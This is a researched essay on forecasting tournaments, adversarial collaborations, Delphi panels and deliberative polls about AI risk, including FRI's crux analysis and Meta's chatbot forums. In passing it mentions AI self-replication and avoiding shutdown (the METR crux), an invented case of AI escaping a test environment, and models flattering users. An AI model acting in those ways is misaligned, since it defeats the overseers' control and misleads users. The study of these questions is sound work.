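FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. About half were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about political events no more than two years ahead. The rest were experts on the various risks.

The tournament had four stages, according to a summary that Rose Hadshar co-wrote with FRI. Participants began with their own forecasts, then argued in teams, and later considered other teams' arguments. FRI rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, and Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes a team competition with cash prizes. Prizes for accuracy work well for questions about the next few years, but they can't reward a correct forecast of human extinction because no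 one would be left to receive them.

The hope was that experts would supply the knowledge, superforecasters would supply the skill at prediction, and the two would settle on similar numbers. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), give the median forecasts for AI:

| Median forecast for 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
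| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

A catastrophe here meant roughly 800 million deaths or more. After four months of discussion, the typical AI expert still thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as the typical superforecaster did. Experts were more worried about the other extinction risks too, but the difference was largest for AI.

Some readers and participants thought the tournament had not given the arguments for AI risk a fair chance. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suspected that many participants had barely encountered them before, and that a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other topics, was too little time to absorb them. Damien Laird, a participant, noticed that people posted less as the months went on. Peter McCluskey, another participant, saw nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning.

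McCluskey also admitted that he had been a poor advocate. He had spent so much time on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, that he had mostly forgotten there were smart people who thought recent progress was hype, and he was unprepared to explain why he disagreed with them. An engineer who discusses AI risk only with her six worried confidants could be similarly unprepared.

### How the near-term forecasts turned out

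*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the participants' forecasts with the outcomes of 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Overall, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

Both groups expected AI progress to be slower than it was. The superforecasters thought an AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts thought 2030. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. According to a machine-written summary in Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, superforecasters had given the AI advances that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts.

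If those averages are right, the experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, though not well. But counting only the advances that happened favours anyone who gives high probabilities to everything. Since the two groups did equally well across all 38 questions, the superforecasters presumably did better on other questions.

The experts may still be wrong about extinction. Someone can be ten years out in a forecast about a mathematics competition because she underestimates how fast AI is improving, and still have good reasons to think that very capable AI would not kill everyone. The sceptics in FRI's next project gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100. They disagreed with the other side mainly about what would happen after that.

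### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

Rosenberg and his team ran the follow-up in April and May 2023 as an adversarial collaboration, a joint study by people who disagree, to find out what would change either side's views.

The project team invited 11 sceptics who had put AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The other 11 were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, and the team expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended some of them.

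Everyone forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, defined as either the world economy staying below $1 trillion a year or the population staying below one million for at least a million years. AI Impacts uses a broader definition in its surveys of researchers that includes severe disempowerment.

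The participants argued mostly on an online forum. Every two weeks, each sceptic also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which each had to summarise the other's views. Moderators led about 35 of these calls and stepped in when written debates turned combative. The sceptics read a series of essays on why this century might be the most important in history, and most attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk. FRI paid everybody by the hour. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31.

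| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so as a group they hardly changed their estimates. The gap between the two groups' medians shrank from 24.9 points to 19.9, almost entirely because six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs.

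But three of the six said they had changed their forecasts because governments and the public took AI more seriously after the release of the language model GPT-4 than they had expected. One of them lowered their forecast from 60% to 30%. A fourth had reconsidered how often other species died out after humans arrived. The fifth had shifted some probability from existential catastrophe to a takeover by AI, and the sixth gave no reason. So at most three people in the concerned group changed their forecasts because of something they heard in the project.

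### How to score a crux

The participants' main task was to look for cruxes. Rosenberg and colleagues define a crux as a question, usually one that will be answered by 2030, whose answer would in expectation greatly change someone's forecast for 2100. Because the expected change depends on how likely each answer is, an event that would sharply raise everyone's forecast is a poor crux if nobody thinks it will happen.

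They illustrate this with a forecaster called Alice, who puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that, by 2030, AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If that happens, she will raise her forecast to 28%. To be consistent, she must lower it to about 15.7% if it doesn't, because 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%.

A crux scores well if the answer would remove a lot of her uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty about an event with probability p is

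H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Alice's uncertainty, H, is zero when she is sure either way and highest at 50%. A crux's value of information is her uncertainty now minus the average uncertainty she expects to have once she knows the answer. With base-10 logarithms, her uncertainty now is H(0.20) = 0.2173, and afterwards it will average 0.35 × H(0.28) + 0.65 × H(0.157) = 0.2128. The crux's value of information is therefore 0.0045, or about 2% of what she would gain from learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen.

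That 2% would have made it one of the better cruxes for the concerned group. The participants and organisers suggested about 250 ideas. The team turned 33 of them into questions that each took about ten minutes to answer, and asked for about an hour's work on four. Even when each person chose the question most useful to them, the median gain was only 5.3% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics.

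Several popular topics scored zero for the median person in both groups, including whether the American economy would grow by at least 4% a year and whether the government would require companies to test AI systems before releasing them. Winning an argument with a colleague about these topics may not change his view of the risk at all.

### One crux with numbers

The best crux for reducing disagreement concerned ARC Evals, an organisation now called METR that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The question was whether it, or a similar project, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. A sceptic with the alias Blake and a concerned participant with the alias Yael gave these forecasts:

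| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe, current forecast | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Existential catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Existential catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

To calculate the expected gap after 2030, the researchers combine Blake's and Yael's probabilities that the testers will find the abilities by taking the geometric mean of their odds. Blake's odds are 0.15/0.85 = 0.176 and Yael's are 0.315/0.685 = 0.460, so the combined odds are 0.285, or a probability of about 22%. The expected gap is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points, roughly one point less than today.

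Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, on which the reduction is 5.35%. They also express it as 1.2 points, apparently by taking 5.35% of the original gap. By either measure, most of this typical pair's disagreement would remain after they learned the answer to one of the best questions anyone could find.

If the testers did find the dangerous abilities, Blake and Yael would disagree more, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake would barely react. The crux brings them closer mainly because Yael would worry less if seven years passed without such a finding. The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake, raising their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, but sees only a 1% chance of such a finding.

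Probability theory also limits how far the sceptics could expect any crux to move them. A consistent forecaster's current estimate must equal the average of her possible later estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Someone at 0.1% therefore cannot think there is more than a 10% chance that she will be above 1% in 2030, because a 10% chance of being at 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

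### Whose change of mind would count

For both groups, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the probability of extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of existential catastrophe, which would lower the median concerned participant's own estimate from 25% to 6%.

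Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said they would not change their forecasts at all if those researchers changed their minds. One of them, alias Gus, explained that the researchers seemed to think very differently from him. Since they had not convinced him so far, he saw little reason to follow them to a new view.

Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were more likely to be treating a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of surprising new evidence than to be following their peers to fit in. This matters for an engineer choosing whom to confide in, because a sceptical colleague may learn more from hearing that another sceptic has become worried than from any number of people who were worried all along.

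The participants were not very good at predicting their own reactions, so a list of what people say would change their minds is at best a rough guide. One question asked them to suppose that AI would kill large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. Concerned participants who spent ten minutes on it gave a median forecast of existential catastrophe of 37%. When they spent about an hour on it, the median was 17%, lower than the forecast they had started with. Concerned participants also often said that particular policies would make little difference to their forecasts, yet three of them lowered their forecasts during the project because policymakers were paying attention.

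### Why they still disagreed

Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence that the groups had not simply misunderstood each other. In a survey at the end, each side's list of the other's best arguments was similar to the other's own list. Sceptics knew that the concerned group thought nobody had solved the problem of aligning AI with human goals, and that competition would make companies careless. Concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought killing every human would be extremely difficult. But some people on both sides complained that the others had misunderstood them, and people can summarise an argument without understanding it well.

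Different expectations about the next few years also explained little of the gap, since no single crux accounted for more than a small part of it. The groups disagreed less when the researchers asked about a longer period and a wider range of bad outcomes, including extinction, AI halving the human population, and AI reducing average well-being to below 4 out of 10.

| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Concerned (median) | Sceptics (median) |
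|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

(The sceptics' column adds up to more than 100% because each figure is a separate median.) Both groups thought something terrible was fairly likely to happen within a thousand years, but they differed on when. The median concerned participant thought AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic thought 2450. Sceptics expected AI to need people for some important tasks long after it had mastered most others, and thought machines would be slow to gain physical abilities.

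The groups also started from different ideas about which outcome needs explaining. Sceptics thought that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group thought that many things would have to go right for it to survive. This difference can greatly affect a forecast. In a hypothetical example, if extinction requires four separate failures, each with a probability of 20%, the probability of extinction is 0.16% (0.2⁴). If survival requires three separate successes, each with a probability of 93%, the probability of extinction is about 20% (1 − 0.93³). These results are close to the two groups' final medians, and each input sounds reasonable on its own.

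This kind of disagreement is hard to settle with facts about AI. A sceptic can say that long theoretical arguments have often failed, and a concerned participant can reply that history contains no good precedent for something more intelligent than people. Both are right, but they still have to judge how much weight to give each point.

The word "sceptic" and the probability estimates alone also make the groups sound further apart on what to do than they were. Several sceptics said they were worried about AI, and one said that even a 1% risk was high. Another thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance.

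### Were the views sincere?

The simplest explanation is that participants believed their forecasts and heard nothing convincing enough to change them. They mostly heard arguments and learned few new facts about AI from one another. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who start from the same assumptions and reason correctly cannot have different estimates if those estimates are common knowledge. The participants started from different assumptions and doubted each other's reasoning, so his theorem does not imply that they should have agreed.

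It is harder to conclude that the arguments for either side were weak. The team had picked people who disagreed strongly and could explain why. The sceptics had also been through the tournament, and anyone persuaded there of the case for AI risk would probably have given a forecast above 1% and not been invited. This left a group of people whom four months of argument had not moved. Most engineers have spent far less time on the question, and the people in the Harvard audience who had heard only a little about the risk moved by 12 points in one evening.

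Lack of time was a reasonable objection to the tournament, but it explains less in this project, because the sceptics spent more than twice as long on it as the concerned group and changed their views less. Longer or more personal contact might still have helped, since the participants never met in person as part of the project. The researchers wonder whether a smaller group of people who work well together would make more progress.

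Concern for reputation could also have kept people from changing their forecasts, since superforecasters are known for good judgement and an AI safety researcher may have built a career on the risk being serious. But six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, against their apparent professional interest, and FRI published everyone's views under aliases. Demand effects should have pushed the sceptics' forecasts up, because the funder's staff had recommended their reading and some of their opponents. The sceptics did not raise their forecasts, which suggests that their stated views were sincere.

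None of this tests whether participants concealed their views. They had to discuss their reasons with the other side, so their forecasts partly reflected what they were willing to say openly. FRI could have checked for this by having an outsider collect a second forecast from each person, which no other participant or organiser would see. If a sceptic had written 0.1% on the forum and 3% on the private form, the arguments would have persuaded that sceptic more than the forum forecast showed.

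### Delphi panels

A Delphi panel avoids this problem by keeping people apart. It is a form of expert elicitation, a structured way to get numerical judgements from experts. Each expert answers alone, reads the others' answers and reasons, and then answers again. The answers are anonymous, so nobody can defer to the most senior person. Reading the reasons can also reveal that two people disagree only because they understood the question differently.

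*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used this method over three rounds with 272 experts. Many of them are named as co-authors, but the organisers collected their answers anonymously. Each expert estimated how much harm the risks in their own field would cause if, over the next five years, governments and organisations carried on as they were, and how much if they made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

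On average, the experts gave AI with dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual, and a 12% chance with practical efforts to reduce the risk. Even with such efforts, the average stayed above 5% for all 24 risks. A few very worried experts can raise these means, as happened in the adversarial collaboration, where the sceptics' initial mean was five times their median.

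After three rounds, the experts still disagreed on some questions. The organisers counted a rating on a five-point scale as a consensus if 90% of the experts were within one point of the median. The experts reached consensus 81% of the time when the median rating was that a group was "extremely vulnerable" to a risk, but only 14% of the time when it was "moderately vulnerable", although the rule allows a wider range of answers in that case. They also disagreed about which risks mattered most. Each expert chose three top concerns out of 24, so if they had chosen at random, an average of 12.5% would have picked each risk. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which 26.8% of the experts picked.

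The rounds did not clear up every misunderstanding. When asked about risks to the welfare of AI systems, some experts rated harm to the systems and others rated harm to people, so the organisers left those answers out of their main charts.

The definition of a catastrophe probably affects forecasts more than the format of the discussion does. In forecasting tournaments, participants have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, far below every figure from the Delphi panel. But the tournament definition required about 800 million deaths, whereas the Delphi panel's included one million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A difference between two teams' forecasts may therefore reflect different definitions rather than different levels of worry.

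Anonymity removes the fear of contradicting a particular person, but an expert can still move towards the group's average just because it seems safer. Asking her to explain each change helps show whether the others' reasons convinced her.

### The IDEA protocol

In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts first look into a question and estimate privately. They then see everyone's estimates and discuss them with a facilitator, who makes sure they agree on what the question means and consider reasons on both sides. Each expert then makes a second private estimate. The group doesn't have to agree on a number, because the facilitator combines these estimates, usually by averaging.

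In an invented example, five engineers estimate the chance that an AI system will escape their company's test environment within a year. The facilitator also records the number each engineer defends in the discussion.

| Engineer | First private estimate | Said in the discussion | Second private estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2% | 2% | 8% |
| Bill | 5% | 5% | 8% |
| Cleo | 10% | 10% | 10% |
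| Dan | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Eve | 60% | 20% | 24% |
| Mean | 19.4% | 9.4% | 14% |

Eve had counted every attempt to escape, including those that the security system would block. She lowered her number once the group agreed to count only successful escapes, more because the question had become clearer than because her view of the danger had changed. Eve persuaded Ana and Bill to worry more by describing two near misses they had not known about. Dan thought 20% throughout but said 10% in front of the others. If the facilitator had averaged what people said aloud, she would have reported 9.4% instead of 14%, and Dan's real view would not have been recorded.

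The median of all three columns is 10%, so a manager who looked only at medians would think that the discussion had changed nothing.

### Does discussion make forecasts more accurate?

Discussion can spread useful information, as it did with the near misses, but it can also give everyone the same mistaken idea. Averaging works well when people make different errors, because the errors partly cancel out. If n forecasters each have a typical error of s, and the correlation between any two people's errors is r, the typical error of their average is

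s × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

Suppose ten engineers are each typically wrong by 20 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.1, their average is typically wrong by 8.7 points. If discussion raises the correlation to 0.5 without making anyone more accurate, the average is typically wrong by 14.8 points. Each engineer's typical error would have to fall to about 12 points for the group to do as well as before. This is why both methods collect private estimates before anyone hears from the others, so the first estimates can still be averaged if the discussion goes badly.

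In political forecasting tournaments in the early 2010s, people randomly assigned to teams predicted events more accurately than people who worked alone. So discussion can help with short-term questions, at least when participants get regular feedback on their results. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that most forecasting research covers periods of up to two years, and that there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change well over many decades. Nobody will be able to score forecasts of extinction by 2100 for a long time. Until then, nobody can check whether discussion made those forecasts more or less accurate, and closer agreement is not evidence of greater accuracy.

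FRI now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys the same people about AI. Its members don't argue in teams, so changes in their forecasts provide little evidence about the effect of conversation. But such a panel could supply the control group that the adversarial collaboration lacked. If concerned experts who never spoke to a sceptic had also lowered their forecasts by five points in the spring of 2023, the news alone could have explained why the concerned group lowered its forecasts.

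## Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies on AI

FRI's participants were forecasters and specialists, and the organisers chose some of them for the views they already held. Deliberative poll organisers instead recruit a cross-section of the public, brief them on the arguments, and measure whether their views change after discussion. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and resources to consider it properly (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, *DeliberationBench*, 2026). Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, has run several of these polls on AI.

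### How a deliberative poll works

Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, describe the online version that the lab uses. It goes roughly like this:

1. A polling company puts a questionnaire to a sample that resembles the population, and asks who would be willing to join a discussion.
2. The organisers randomly divide the volunteers into participants and a control group, which gets no briefing and has no discussion.
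3. Participants receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. Outside advisers have checked it for balance.
4. Participants talk by video in randomly assigned groups of about ten. Software manages the queue of speakers, who get up to 45 seconds each, and prompts people who have not spoken.
5. Each group writes questions for a panel of experts with competing views, who answer them in front of all the groups.
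6. Participants and the control group answer the questionnaire again.

Members of like-minded groups tend to push one another further in the direction they already lean. The mixed groups and balanced briefing make this less likely.

Participants in a deliberative poll never have to agree on anything, and each fills in the second questionnaire alone. Someone who nodded along in the discussion but still disagrees can say so without the others finding out. Changes in the answers therefore reflect changes in private views (P), apart from any wish to please the organisers, who can match each person's answers before and after. But deliberative polls don't usually count how many people express a view by name (E), so they can detect persuasion but not disclosure.

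A citizens' assembly also brings together a varied group of ordinary people, but its members write joint recommendations, usually over several days. They vote on what to include, so the final text is the group's expressed view. A member with an unusual worry may drop it to reach an agreement, and readers of the recommendations cannot tell whether she changed her mind or compromised.

### Meta's forum on chatbots

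In October 2023, Meta, which develops AI chatbots, held a deliberative poll with the Stanford lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend discussing how chatbots should behave, including whether they should seem human and whether people should be able to use them for romantic relationships. Meta chose the four countries. An advisory committee vetted the briefing and provided many of the experts.

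In all four countries, more people thought AI had a positive impact after the discussions than before:

| Thought AI has a positive impact | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% | +4.1 points |
| Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% | +4.6 points |
| Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% | +8.8 points |
| United States | 49.8% | 54.4% | +4.6 points |

Alice Siu, associate director of the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, said the shift was especially notable among people who had been unfamiliar with AI, according to the lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*. Newcomers to the subject also changed their views most at the Harvard talk, but there they became more worried. Soares spoke about extinction at Harvard, while the people in Meta's forum spent a weekend on the features of a product.

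*Deliberation and AI Optimism* (Arnesen, Tai and Serban) cites previous research as showing that deliberative polling can make people more optimistic about AI. Meta's forum is weaker evidence for this than its design suggests, because the published comparisons with the control group cover the policy proposals but not the question about AI's overall impact. People who never joined a discussion might also have become more positive.

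Some participants may also have become more positive because they tried the technology. The share who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose by 7 to 12 points between the two questionnaires, an increase Chang and colleagues attribute to the event. Someone who used ChatGPT for the first time and liked it would have changed her private view, but not because of anything another participant said.

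"Optimism" is also a crude summary, because people apparently came to see both more benefits and more problems. In Spain, where positive views rose most, the share who thought chatbots reproduce biases in their training data rose from 52.6% to 63.9%, and the share who thought chatbots raised concerns about privacy and data security rose from 66.2% to 73.6%.

### What the control group adds

The control group's opinions on some of the policy proposals changed too. Americans rated, from 0 to 10, whether chatbots should use someone's past conversations without telling them. Participants' average rating fell from 5.11 to 4.15, while the average in the control group, whose members only answered the questions twice, fell from 5.14 to 4.77. So more than a third of the participants' drop would probably have happened without the forum, leaving about 0.6 points attributable to it.

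Chang and colleagues made this comparison for 36 proposals in each of the four countries, for a total of 144 comparisons. The change among participants differed significantly from the change in the control group in 30 of them, when chance alone would produce about seven. Deliberation evidently changed some private views, but it had no detectable effect in most cases, including on 32 of the 36 proposals in the United States.

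The control group is not a perfect match for the participants. Of about 16,000 people interviewed by the polling company YouGov, a third were interested in taking part. Only 39% of those invited to the discussions completed the process, while 74% of the control group answered the second questionnaire, which took much less effort than attending. The control group therefore includes many people who would not have turned up for a weekend of discussion.

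This may be why the two groups in Germany gave significantly different answers on 13 of the 36 proposals before the event. Chance alone would produce about two. Most of the differences were small, and comparing changes in ratings rather than final ratings removes them. But people who spend a weekend discussing chatbots may also be more willing to change their minds about them, and the comparison cannot correct for that.

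Meta and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab have collaborated on other forums about AI. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the lab, also reports on how ordinary people see the technology's costs and benefits. The lab's *AI Wearables* covers a forum on privacy and wearable devices, with 300 participants in the United States and 250 in India.

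### Two polls in late 2025

In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a poll on AI regulation with 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67 respectively. According to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, the proposals came from a Colorado law on algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, for example in hiring, healthcare and housing. The law did not cover generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. The agenda included little about the risk of a future AI system escaping human control.

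The Colorado group was also small. If half of 52 randomly chosen people support a proposal, the margin of error is about 14 points either way, so the group could easily miss a change as large as those in Meta's forum.

A month later, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab worked with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft on the forum, and academics and non-profit organisations vetted the briefing. The lab's *People Shaping AI*, which announced the results, does not say who paid for the forum.

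Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial decisions. In discussion, they were open to these riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as having the agent ask for approval before completing an action.

The announcement presents this as a finding of the deliberation but gives no before-and-after figures. Participants may have become more open to riskier uses, or they may have held the same conditional view all along. Someone who opposes letting an agent move her money can, without changing her mind, accept one that asks first, because that is a different proposal.

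The companies' involvement does not show that the results were biased, and it was sensible to have outsiders vet the briefing. But the forum was about how to develop and deploy agents, which leaves less room for the opinion that companies should not build some agents at all. Even a briefing that treats both sides of every proposal fairly can omit the one a worried participant would most like to discuss.

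### What averages hide

An average can stay the same while many people change their minds in opposite directions. In an invented example, four people rate how worried they are about AI from 0 to 10, before and after a discussion:

| | Ines | Jon | Kim | Leo | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| After, if everyone keeps their place | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| After, if people change places | 6 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

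In both outcomes, the average stays at 5 and the variance, a measure of how far apart people are, halves. If everyone keeps their place in the ranking, Ines and Leo have each moved a little towards the middle. If people change places, Ines ends up more worried than Leo, who used to be the most worried of the four.

Goyal and colleagues measure this with Kendall's rank correlation, τ (tau). They take every possible pair of people and check whether the one with the higher rating before the discussion still has the higher rating afterwards:

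τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reverse order) / all pairs

If everyone keeps their place, τ is 1. In the outcome where people change places, three of the six pairs are in the same order and three are reversed, so τ is 0.

They also measure whether extreme views soften, using the correlation between each person's starting rating and the change in that rating, with the sign reversed. The measure is positive when people who start high tend to come down and people who start low tend to go up. Some softening will appear by chance, since the measure would be about 0.71 even if everyone answered at random both times.

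The researchers applied all three measures to Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots and its 2022 forum on bullying in virtual worlds. The 2022 forum had 6,342 participants in 32 countries.

| Median across questions | 2022 participants | 2022 control group | 2023 participants | 2023 control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation (τ) | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| Change in variance | −4.0% | −6.8% | −9.3% | −5.8% |
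| Softening of extremes | 0.591 | 0.582 | 0.564 | 0.526 |

Participants changed places more than the control group did on 69 of 71 questions in 2022 and 41 of 44 in 2023. The effect is consistent but small. The share of pairs that reversed order, (1 − τ)/2, was about 34% among the 2023 participants and 31% in the control group. Most of the reordering therefore occurs even without discussion, presumably because people do not give exactly the same answers twice.

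In the 2023 forum, participants' opinions moved closer together on 40 of 44 questions. In the 2022 forum, they moved further apart on 28 of 71 questions, compared with 2 of 71 in the control group. So deliberation does not reliably produce consensus, even when groups are mixed and the briefing is balanced. In both forums, extreme opinions softened slightly more among participants than in the control group.

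Goyal and colleagues suggest that the order of people's views changes because they are reconsidering the issue, whereas conformity would leave the order the same. But conformity within small groups can also reorder people across the whole forum. Suppose one group has members at 2 and 6, another has members at 5 and 9, and everyone moves halfway toward their own group's average. The person at 6 drops to 5 and the person at 5 rises to 6, so they change places through conformity alone. Because the researchers calculate τ across all participants, it cannot rule out this explanation.

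The analysis also leaves out anyone who answered "no opinion" in either questionnaire. In the 2023 forum, the share of these answers fell from 9.2% to 5.9% among participants and barely changed in the control group. Some participants apparently formed a view for the first time, and this would matter more for a subject many people have never thought about, such as extinction from AI.

### Which arguments people follow

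Goyal and colleagues studied what happens inside the groups using a 2021 deliberation in which 617 people from American colleges and universities discussed political, climate and economic reforms. They had a language model rate 6,232 statements for whether each supported the proposal, gave examples to back up the speaker's point, or added something new.

Participants' private opinions tended to move toward the views expressed in their group. In groups whose statements were one step more supportive on a 0–2 scale, the average rating rose by 1.6 points more on a 0–10 scale. People who said nothing about a proposal also moved, by 1.2 points, so the shift was not just the result of speakers persuading themselves.

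The relationship was stronger when speakers gave examples or anecdotes, but whether they gave new information made no detectable difference. An engineer who describes a specific test result may therefore persuade her colleagues more than one who only says she is worried, even if they have already heard about the result.

There was no control group, and the researchers warn that the results do not prove that the statements caused the change. Some speakers may have changed their minds while reading the briefing and then said so in the discussion. This explanation is weaker for people who only listened, but they may have read the same briefing and reacted the same way.

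### Talking to a language model instead

Hewitt and colleagues tested whether people change their minds in a similar way when they talk to a language model. They recruited 4,088 Americans online and used 65 proposals from four of the lab's earlier polls, including 34 from Meta's forum on chatbots. They assigned three-quarters of the participants to discuss a set of proposals with one of six models. The control group talked to a model about travel. Grants from the Future of Life Foundation, the Institute for Humane Studies, the Cosmos Institute and FIRE supported the work.

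Conversations about the proposals lasted ten minutes on average. For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in opinion with the change in the original poll. The two were positively correlated, both for proposals on chatbots and for those on American politics. There was no detectable correlation among people who had talked about travel instead.

Someone talking alone with a language model has no group to fit in with and no colleagues to disclose anything to, so the result suggests that some of the persuasion in deliberative polls comes from information and arguments that people could get elsewhere. It does not show that the two kinds of conversation work the same way. The models may have been trained on the polls' published results and repeated the arguments that worked there.

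In the original polls, opinions moved closer together, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on the 0-to-10 scale. But after conversations with a model, opinions were slightly more spread out, and the gap between the parties stayed about the same. The increase in spread was not clearly larger than in the travel group, so it may have had little to do with what people discussed.

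Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may be more likely than people with opposing views to tell users what they want to hear. If they are right, someone who discusses AI risk with a chatbot could become more confident in their existing view, whether frightened or dismissive.

### The Lausanne assembly

In November 2025, 40 people met over two weekends at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, to write recommendations on AI. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses in French-speaking Switzerland, and 734 people answered a questionnaire. The organisers drew the 40 participants from the 177 respondents who were available for all four days, using a weighted lottery that kept the group close to the population in age, sex, education and politics. The EPFL AI Center and the foundation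 Stiftung Mercator Schweiz paid for the project.

Members spent most of the first weekend learning about AI from experts and politicians and listing the issues that mattered to them. On the second weekend, they narrowed these to five and wrote 20 proposals, settling disagreements by vote where necessary. They called for a federal AI office, a label for work made by humans, a levy on companies whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a task force against cybercrime. They also asked for long-term funding for AI research and named EPFL, which organised the project, as one possible recipient. This raises a possible conflict of interest, although members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11.

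When the questionnaire asked about several possible problems, 63% of the 734 respondents said they were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable. If the 40 members were typical, about 25 of them shared that concern, but none of their 20 proposals deals with it directly. The members came closest in the preamble, where they called for limits on the ability of AI systems to make decisions on their own.

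Uncontrollable AI may have missed the assembly's list of five issues simply because more people were concerned about malicious use (81%), fake content (77%) and privacy (65%). A worry that most members share can still lose a vote on priorities if few of them put it first. Members may also have found it easier to propose something practical about cybercrime than about uncontrollable AI. They could instead have kept the fear to themselves because it sounded extreme in a room full of strangers, though the questionnaire results favour the simpler explanation. The organisers could learn more by checking how the 40 members had answered the questionnaire and whether anyone raised the subject in the discussions.

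On average, the 39 members who completed a survey at the end reported a more favourable view of AI than before. The 137 volunteers who did not take part would have made a good control group. A more favourable view of AI in general does not show that members had become less concerned about losing control of it.

### High risk without extinction

Zhang (2024), who led the US Public Assembly on High Risk Artificial Intelligence, reports in *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* that 40 randomly selected Americans met by video over eight days and heard from eight computer scientists and AI ethicists. According to DataGovHub, Zhang's team and the Center for New Democratic Processes organised the assembly and paid the participants for their time.

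"High risk" referred to present-day uses of AI, such as face recognition and the analysis of health records, search histories and administrative data. Participants saw benefits in these uses but worried about discrimination, privacy and wrong diagnoses. More participants held developers and deployers responsible for harm than held users responsible. Most wanted government agencies and courts, rather than developers, to decide who was accountable. Zhang does not mention extinction in her account.

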